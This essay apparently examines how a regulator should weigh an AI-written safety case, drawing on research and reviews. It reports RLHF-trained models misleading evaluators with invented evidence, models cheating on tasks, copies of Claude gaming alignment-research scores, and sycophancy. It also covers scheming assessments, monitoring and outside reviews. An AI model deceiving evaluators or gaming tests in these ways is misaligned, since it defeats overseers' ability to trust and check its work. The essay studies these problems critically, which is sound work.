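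Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect with two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows their miss rate, which is how often they approved work that was wrong.

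| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A reward model's prediction of how people would judge the argument | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | A reward model's prediction of what chatbot users would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's accuracy barely improved, so these results look like the last row of the invented example. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when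 it was wrong.

They also tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, but here it did about as well as guessing. This is a reason for caution about Carlsmith's second kind of evidence, since a model can mislead readers without anything inside it resembling a plan to deceive.

However, the experiment has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the question-answering model usually saw only the opening of the story, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to work out the answer. The reward models didn't see the story at all. Training could therefore hardly teach the model to answer correctly, though it could still teach it to sound correct.

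Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used chatbot users' preferences, this time with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score no longer went up while accuracy went down. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. That pattern didn't return, though, so the cuts alone can't explain it.

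They didn't repeat the part with human readers, so nobody knows whether the miss rate also rose in the corrected version, as it does in the second row of the invented example. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the model saw only part of the problem in about a third of cases.

In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. A careful developer wouldn't train a model this way, but a regulator who can't see the records of two thousand trials is in much the same position as the reward model. The experiment is best read as evidence of what happens when an author can't find the right answer and its judges can't check.

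There is also evidence that ordinary training can make models less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews research in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their beliefs, and training on those preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on users' feedback has led commercial systems to mislead people.

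A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured what happens when developers aim directly at persuasion. In three experiments, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods worked by getting the models to use relevant information quickly and strategically. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

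When these models give many specific facts, it could be a sign that someone tuned them to persuade as easily as a sign of expertise. The finding compares methods, so it doesn't show that the most persuasive argument in any particular conversation was the least accurate. It also doesn't show that a model trained to give correct answers would have to become less convincing.

### How reliable AI-written work was in 2026

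The best evidence for trusting an AI author comes from theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems with answers that are hard to guess. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under three dollars each. Most of its disagreements with the experts in this test were due to the experts' errors. It had at first seemed to get several more problems wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and their corrected answers matched the model's.

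A regulator who distrusts a calculation because an AI system wrote it should therefore ask who would have done it better. But Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so a model could have scored well while explaining its reasoning badly. They also ran each model only once under each set of conditions, and every problem was well defined and had a known answer, which is rarely true of the question of whether a dosing system is safe.

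AI systems have succeeded much less often when asked to produce a whole piece of research. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave them 56 tasks that physicists had drawn from their own projects. For each task, the system had to read the literature, choose a method, get the results and write a paper. It passed if its numbers were right and its paper met every requirement the physicists considered essential. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%.

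Claude Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 45.8% of its attempts, but about two in five of those attempts still failed on something essential. Someone who checked only the numbers would have accepted these failed attempts too.

GPT-6 Astra thus succeeded 98% of the time in one study and 23% in the other. Some of this gap is due to difficulty, since the physicists had spent far longer than a day on their original projects. The gap still matters for Carlsmith's proposal to use an AI system's behaviour on work that people can grade to predict its behaviour on work that they can't. Someone who extrapolated from the calculations to the research papers would have trusted the papers far too much.

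Physicists who examined GPT-6 Astra's failures found that the most common problem, in 48% of failed attempts, was a lack of rigour. The system rarely lacked knowledge of physics. A typical example is what You and colleagues call circular self-verification, in which the system tests its result with a method that relies on the same wrong assumption. The paper's claim that the result passed a test can then be true, although the test could not have exposed the mistake. If the regulator reads that the author validated its own estimate of the failure rate, she should find out whether a wrong estimate would have failed the validation.

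Results in AI research are similar. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems two research questions from unpublished papers and had the original authors review the results. The systems did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the systems' papers. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be unusually strict when reviewing work on their own subject.

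Some AI systems also cheat, for example by finding a way to pass a test without doing the task. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 11 hours, if cheating counted as failure. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider the higher figure reliable, but the gap shows how badly someone could overrate a model by checking only whether its work passed. METR also believes a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate from one set of tasks may not hold for another.

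Models differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. On one part of *PHYRD* (2026), a test of reproducing and extending physics research, 20 of a GPT model's 31 wrong answers were incomplete derivations or conclusions, while 29 of GLM's 47 were calculation errors. A reader with limited time would do best to look for missing steps in the GPT model's work and check the calculations in GLM's.

Better tools and better models may leave mistakes that are harder to find. Across 209 pairs of answers in *PHYRD*, giving models tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) found that stronger models seldom apply the wrong physics and more often miscalculate, answer a slightly different question, or give a familiar textbook result where the problem needs another one. A reader who half remembers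 the textbook could easily miss the last kind of mistake, because the answer would look right.

Chandra and colleagues tested five AI systems on 50 problems. The systems' scores show how much the label "AI" leaves out. Suppose someone picks one of the five at random and shows a reader its answer to one of the problems.

| What the reader knows about the author | How confident she should be in the answer |
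|---|---|
| It is one of the five AI systems | 71% |
| It is GPT-6 Astra | 98% |
| It is Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% |
| It is Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% |
| It is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% |
| It is GLM 5.3 | 42% |

A reader who knows only that an AI system wrote the answer will trust the weakest author too much and the strongest too little. Knowing which model wrote it isn't enough either, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the two physics tests show. She also needs to know what kind of task the model was doing and what its training and instructions rewarded. Learning that GPT-6 Astra did a calculation should change her confidence by a very different amount than learning that a model tuned for persuasion wrote a summary.

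### Whether AI-written text is testimony

Some people think that readers should treat AI-written text differently however reliable it becomes. In the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen considers two people who think in different ways but publish identical texts. He argues that the thought behind each text still matters, even though readers see only the text, and that this thought is mainly what they care about.

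On this account, someone who asserts a claim implies that they believe it for good reasons and stakes some of their reputation on it. Others can ask them what they meant, which alternatives they rejected and where they are least sure. Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody does any of this for a sentence from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and describes such a sentence as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason".

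The essay also describes a practical problem with claims that have no clear origin. Suppose David thinks badly of Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both repeating what Eve told them, David has only one witness. He can find this out by asking them. According to Benson-Tilsen, AI-written text tends to summarize what people generally think without giving sources, so a reader can't trace a claim back this way. A regulator who finds the same claim in three AI-written reports would not know whether it came from three independent sources or one.

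A commenter on the essay responded with two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which anyone with a computer can confirm. The other is a collection of interviews in which Vietnam veterans describe human rights abuses. If an AI system turns out to have written both, the interviews are worthless, but the number still disproves the conjecture. This seems right, and it limits Benson-Tilsen's claim to the parts of a text that readers have to take on trust. In the regulator's document, readers have to take the two thousand trials on trust, but they can check the arithmetic on page eight themselves.

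A source can provide evidence without testifying, even when readers can't check its output. People rely on a thermometer, which has no beliefs or reputation to lose, because they know how accurate thermometers are. DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that a language model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances, but not as an ordinary credible testifier, whose word is enough to justify a belief. A record like GPT-6 Astra's on physics calculations gives readers a reason to rely on the model for similar calculations, whether or not anyone is asserting the results.

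Benson-Tilsen is right that readers lose something when they can't usefully question an author. An AI system will answer questions, but its answers may be less informative than a person's. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models trained on human feedback may take a challenge as a sign that they were wrong and back down even when they were right. If a model backs down as often when it is right as when it is wrong, its backing down is no evidence of a mistake. The regulator would learn more by asking it for a source or a calculation she could check.

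Another objection is that the essay makes ad hominem attacks respectable, because its advice is to care more about the author's thinking than about the meaning of the words. By the earlier test for replies about an author, a reader can legitimately refuse to take an AI system's word about trials if no one has checked them and the system has no relevant record. It is a fallacy, though, to call a calculation worthless because nobody stands behind it. Benson-Tilsen's advice not to read AI-written text as though someone had written it fits the refusal to trust the system about the trials, but it gives no reason to ignore reasoning that a reader can follow for herself.

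A person can also supply the missing testimony by vouching for the text. One commenter compared AI-written text to ghostwriting, where the person who publishes the words takes responsibility for them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) lets AI systems update the documentation for his code, but he himself writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses the word "I". He removes sentences like "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain" because the AI system has made up a reason for his decision.

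LessWrong, which published Benson-Tilsen's essay, drew on it for the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which requires authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks. The reason given is that authors who are asked about a sentence they didn't write may discover that they don't believe it. This reason doesn't require that AI systems lack thoughts. One researcher who edits with AI asked whether authors could instead declare that they stood by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it, having seen even respected users misjudge whether they stood by their text.

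The moderator's worry applies more strongly to a safety case. Suppose an engineer at the company reads the ten AI-written pages and signs them. Her signature is evidence for the regulator only to the extent that she would have refused to sign a flawed document, and the text may have convinced her too. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, one student's approval could multiply the odds that a program worked by at most 3.4 before the model's training and 2.1 after it. The engineer would have more time and expertise than those students, but the regulator should still ask which claims she checked against something other than the document.

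## Safety cases written by AI systems

Engineers learned to distrust safety cases long before AI systems could write them. Their methods for setting out a case and listing reasons to doubt it work no matter who wrote the case, so a reader can use them to see which parts of an AI-written case depend on trusting the AI.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a type of assurance case, which is an argument that a system has some important property. In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2013) wants the reasoning in assurance cases to approach the standards of mathematical proof, although the evidence it starts from may be inconclusive.

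A safety case begins with a top-level claim, usually that the system is acceptably safe. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) explains that the writer then divides this claim into smaller ones about particular hazards, subsystems or operating conditions, and presents evidence for each. In the regulator's document, the top-level claim is that the dosing system is safe enough for the hospital. Seven claims support it, each stating that the developer has dealt with one hazard, and each is supported by evidence such as the two thousand trials. The inference from the seven claims to the top-level claim holds only if there are no other hazards.

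A reader of a safety case has to judge the evidence, the assumptions and the reasons given for each step. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) notes that this judgement is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Engineers also disagree about how to combine these judgements into a degree of confidence. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein) proposes that confidence should grow as people eliminate reasons for doubt.

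These doubts are defeaters, and engineers sort them much as Pollock does. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) adds the term "undermining defeater" for a reason to think a statement of evidence is wrong. The examples in the table are invented.

| Defeater | What it casts doubt on | Example for the dosing system |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The pump can give a double dose after a power cut |
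| Undermining | The evidence | The trial records show the recommended doses, which may differ from the doses patients received |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | None of the trial patients had kidney disease |

An author who wants approval can make a long, reassuring list of eliminated doubts by choosing ones that are easy to answer, so it matters who writes the list. BlackBerry QNX, a software company, asks its engineers to argue that their own system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias makes them look harder for problems. Viger uses AI systems to suggest defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety case.

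Using an AI system to suggest doubts about a safety case is much safer than using it to write one. If the system suggests that a pump might fail after a power cut, an engineer can test the pump, and she loses only the time if the suggestion is wrong. She needs to trust the system only if she assumes that its list of doubts is complete.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had already drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an inquiry for the British government. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

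Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that their task was to show from old documents that the aircraft was safe, rather than look for gaps in its safety.

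People asked to argue that an aircraft is safe will probably write a favourable document whether or not it is. Suppose they would do so for 95% of safe aircraft and 90% of unsafe ones. Receiving the document should then raise a reader's confidence that the aircraft is safe from 50% to only about 51%, even if nobody lied. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long criticised safety cases on similar grounds, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

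A competent reader who knew nothing about the authors could still have found some of the errors by checking the text, but would have found it harder to tell that hardly anyone had looked for new dangers. Examining how people produced a safety case isn't enough either. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed audits that looked only at process among the failings of the military's safety cases. He had also recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably so that authors would start by looking for risks.

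### Mistakes without any intent to deceive

An AI system could write a misleading safety case even if it had no interest in getting the case approved. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan to have AI systems do more and more of the alignment research, which aims to make later AI systems behave as people intend. Each generation of AI would help to assess whether the next is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the assessment was good enough, developers would release the next generation, which would help to assess the one after. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that the AI researchers are themselves scheming, and argue that the assessments could still be convincing and badly wrong.

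Their argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack them. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, whereas experts may reasonably disagree about the result of a fuzzy one. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus, which almost anyone can do. Others are hard to supervise because people's judgement is systematically wrong. For example, 19th-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no evidence for it.

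Bowkis and colleagues think that assessing an advanced AI system involves at least two of these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks: judging what indirect measurements show, and combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Indirect measurements are needed because nobody can safely release a dangerous system just to see what it does. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that its tests are only proxies for how a model will behave in every situation it might meet. The company was surprised to find that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test can make a model look worse than it is as well as better.

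People also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-written research may be harder to find. The first is that training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers overlook. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would. For instance, a system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it was in a test. A reviewer could easily fix the name, but might never think to check it.

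AI systems that do research and share training data and parameters are likely to make the same mistakes, so their work is more correlated than work by different people. They can also produce far more research than people can, which pressures reviewers to read quickly and makes it harder to trace how one result depends on another. The safety of a very advanced system might also depend on arguments that no person can follow, and reviewers couldn't find the errors in those arguments.

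Some of these reasons matter more to the regulator than others. She can require an argument she can follow, although she might then have to reject a correct one she can't. She can search for a strange kind of mistake once someone has pointed it out. Shared blind spots and the effects of training on approval are harder for her to deal with, because neither is visible in the text. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect that errors in AI-written research will be harder to find, but they don't show how much harder, because they don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written and human-written research.

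In most fields, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think this won't work for an advanced AI system, because developers might learn that their assessment was too optimistic only after releasing the system. The regulator is in a better position because she could first allow the hospital to use the dosing system on a few patients, with a pharmacist approving each dose, and learn from the system's mistakes before they hurt anyone. An AI-written safety case for this limited trial needs to support a much weaker conclusion than one for unsupervised use.

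### Ten papers that share one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if each study in it is accurate about its own uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that one AI system has written ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong too.

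Suppose each paper has a 0.8 probability of being favourable if the system is safe and a 0.4 probability if it isn't. One favourable paper doubles the odds that the system is safe, so ten independent ones multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A reader who began 50% confident that the system was safe would end up 99.9% confident.

Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, each paper comes out favourable with probability 0.8 whether or not the system is safe. For a safe system, the probability of ten favourable papers is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, whether or not the assumption holds. For an unsafe system, it is

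0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0216

The Bayes factor is therefore 0.107 / 0.0216, or about 5, and the reader should be only 83% confident. Nearly all of the 0.0216 comes from the possibility that the assumption is false.

The chance that each paper is wrong is only part of the problem. Ten papers would still provide strong evidence if each rested on a separate assumption with its own 20% chance of being false.

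| Favourable papers | Factor with no doubtful assumptions | Factor with separate assumptions | Factor with one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 165 | 5.0 |

With one shared assumption, the factor can't exceed 5 however many papers the AI system writes. The reader would gain much more by having someone test the assumption. If the test reduced the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, the same ten papers would have a factor of about 48, and her confidence would rise to 98%. The ten favourable results alone raise the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 33%, since unanimous results are more likely if the papers would have come out favourable anyway.

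The reader may not know what the papers share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers can be dependent as a group even if every pair of them is independent. They mention Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal to map such dependencies in a safety case with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which others. The map can help, but it includes only the dependencies its maker knows about.

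The regulator could also ask the AI system to pick the three most important papers, then study those closely herself. She would have fewer connections to trace, but she would be relying on the system's judgement of which papers matter. If the system chose them to get a favourable decision, or merely because it had learned what readers like, its choice could be another case of filtered evidence.

### Training AI researchers to find the truth

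Yudkowsky and John Wentworth worry that people who don't know how to do alignment research will train AI systems to repeat their own bad ideas back to them. Clymer (2025), responding to them in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, thinks people can avoid this by rewarding the way a system reaches its conclusions. Graders would score whether the system responds sensibly to evidence and recognises important uncertainties, which they can often judge without knowing the right answer.

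The choice of questions matters because graders may reward answers they agree with. Clymer would ask, for example, how student loan policies will affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several AI systems under slightly different conditions, then let them research and debate an important question, such as whether to release a model. To test the method, developers could withhold everything published after 2020 and check whether the systems forecast better than people and rediscover major results from later years.

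This would give readers a record of how often the systems are right, like the one they have for GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations. That record would be weaker evidence about questions nobody has settled, and one commenter on Clymer's post pointed out that an AI system might know whether it was doing original research or work that people could grade. Systems trained in similar ways could also share an error, in which case their agreement would resemble that of the ten papers.

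Clymer's plan assumes that the systems start out without serious misalignment and can stay that way as their research gets harder. A system that had learned to seek approval would also look for the truth during training, as long as graders rewarded it for doing so. Clymer sets a modest standard, though. He thinks developers should rely on the systems if this leads to better conclusions than people would otherwise reach, even if some errors remain. Readers should apply the same standard to a safety case, because the usual alternative is a human author, who would also be flawed.

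AI systems have already done alignment research with measurable results. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude looked for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the stronger model could achieve, while two human researchers closed 23%. But the best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. The copies of Claude also tried to game the score, for example by skipping the weak teacher and telling the strong model to choose the most common answer.

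A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested AI systems as researchers on ten problems, including deception and flattery. The systems developed training methods that improved small models' scores on public tests. Depending on the problem, the best method closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On all ten problems, the best method also raised scores on a further test that the AI systems had never seen.

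For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten problems, and the best AI-written method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair contest, since the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The AI researchers' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably made it look somewhat better than it was.

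The study dealt with selection better than most do. Before seeing any results, each AI researcher had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper afterwards. A separate AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way or if the paper left out something essential. Chen and colleagues also reported the scores of all the attempts, so readers can compare the winning method with the others.

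Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a winning method, but the team notes that its AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

This is good evidence that AI systems can improve a score that other people have chosen and protected. Readers could rely on the tests, so they hardly needed to trust the authors. Chen and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues, say that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. They add that developers may have no test for new or rare failures. A safety case has to argue that good scores on the available tests mean the system is safe, and rerunning the tests could not settle that claim.

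The scores may also be less informative than they look. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by hiding one test and running separate simulated conversations. The trained models usually behaved better in those conversations too. A regulator reading a safety case should ask whether the developer withheld any tests from the people and AI systems that did the training.

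### Outside reviewers

Reviewers who assess an AI company's argument about its own models also have to judge the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure as a safety case. Anthropic makes eight main claims, several with subclaims, to argue that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. One is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, which is like the claim in the regulator's document that there are only seven hazards.

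The report includes Claude's review of this assessment. Readers can check any mistake Claude finds. Its agreement is weaker evidence, because Claude may share blind spots with the models under assessment. To judge how much that agreement supports the assessment, readers would need to know how often Claude approves bad ones.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted the conclusion of the same argument but cast doubt on much of its reasoning. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

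The review also shows that readers can learn about an author from what the author omits. Anthropic gave the reviewers examples that it had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader could not have discovered this by checking every sentence of the public report.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments. The criticism in the review is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't vetoing unfavourable reviews, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic vetoed others.

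METR has also objected to an argument without calling its conclusion false. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. For a later review, published in November, METR had much greater access to Anthropic's data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use that July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

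More access for reviewers doesn't always give the public more to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work, but that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from their published report because the company considered it proprietary. Other readers therefore have to accept part of METR's conclusion as testimony. In deciding how much to trust it, they can consider that METR was free to disclose whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for future access.

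### What to ask about an AI author

The answers to a few questions could greatly change the regulator's estimate of how likely this AI system was to write a convincing case for an unsafe dosing system.

| Question | An answer that strengthens the case | An answer that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the AI system's training reward? | Correct answers to questions with known solutions | Approval from readers who couldn't check |
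| How well has it done on similar work? | It rarely wrote a convincing case for a system that experts knew to be unsafe | It often did, or nobody has tested it |
| How many drafts did it write, and who chose this one? | It wrote one, or the regulator can see them all | The developer chose the best of many |
| When did it decide which tests to report? | Before anyone saw the results | Afterwards |
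| Who checked the premises? | People with access to the hospital's own records | Other copies of the same AI system |
| Is there evidence about its aims? | Outside reviewers examined its training and monitoring records | The developer offers only its own assurance |

Some developers have begun to give outsiders the access needed to answer the last question. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement for Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, to work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether models do so in difficult tests or have tried to during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Reassuring findings would make it less likely that an AI author had hidden a flaw on purpose. They would be of little help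 in ruling out honest mistakes, so the regulator would still need a record of the AI's work to check for those.

None of these answers should change her confidence in a step she has reliably checked, such as a machine-checked proof about the maximum dose. But the number of drafts matters a great deal to the claim that there are only seven hazards, because the developer may have chosen the draft with the shortest list.

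The regulator could extend the earlier test, which used only devices known to be unsafe, by including safe ones. Suppose she shuffles the files on 40 older dosing systems, 20 of which later turned out to be unsafe, and gives them to the AI system to write a safety case for each. Colleagues who don't know the outcomes then judge the cases. If they find 16 of the 20 cases for safe systems convincing and 2 of the 20 for unsafe ones, the Bayes factor for a convincing case is about 8. If they find 16 and 12 convincing, it is about 1.3, and a convincing case from this AI system should raise her confidence that a device is safe from 50% to only 57%.

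Twenty unsafe systems are too few for a precise figure. An author that can write convincing cases for anywhere from about 1% to 32% of unsafe systems could plausibly succeed with 2 out of 20, so the true factor could be as low as 2.5. She would also have to make sure that the AI system's training data didn't cover the old failures and that the developer hadn't chosen the 40 files.
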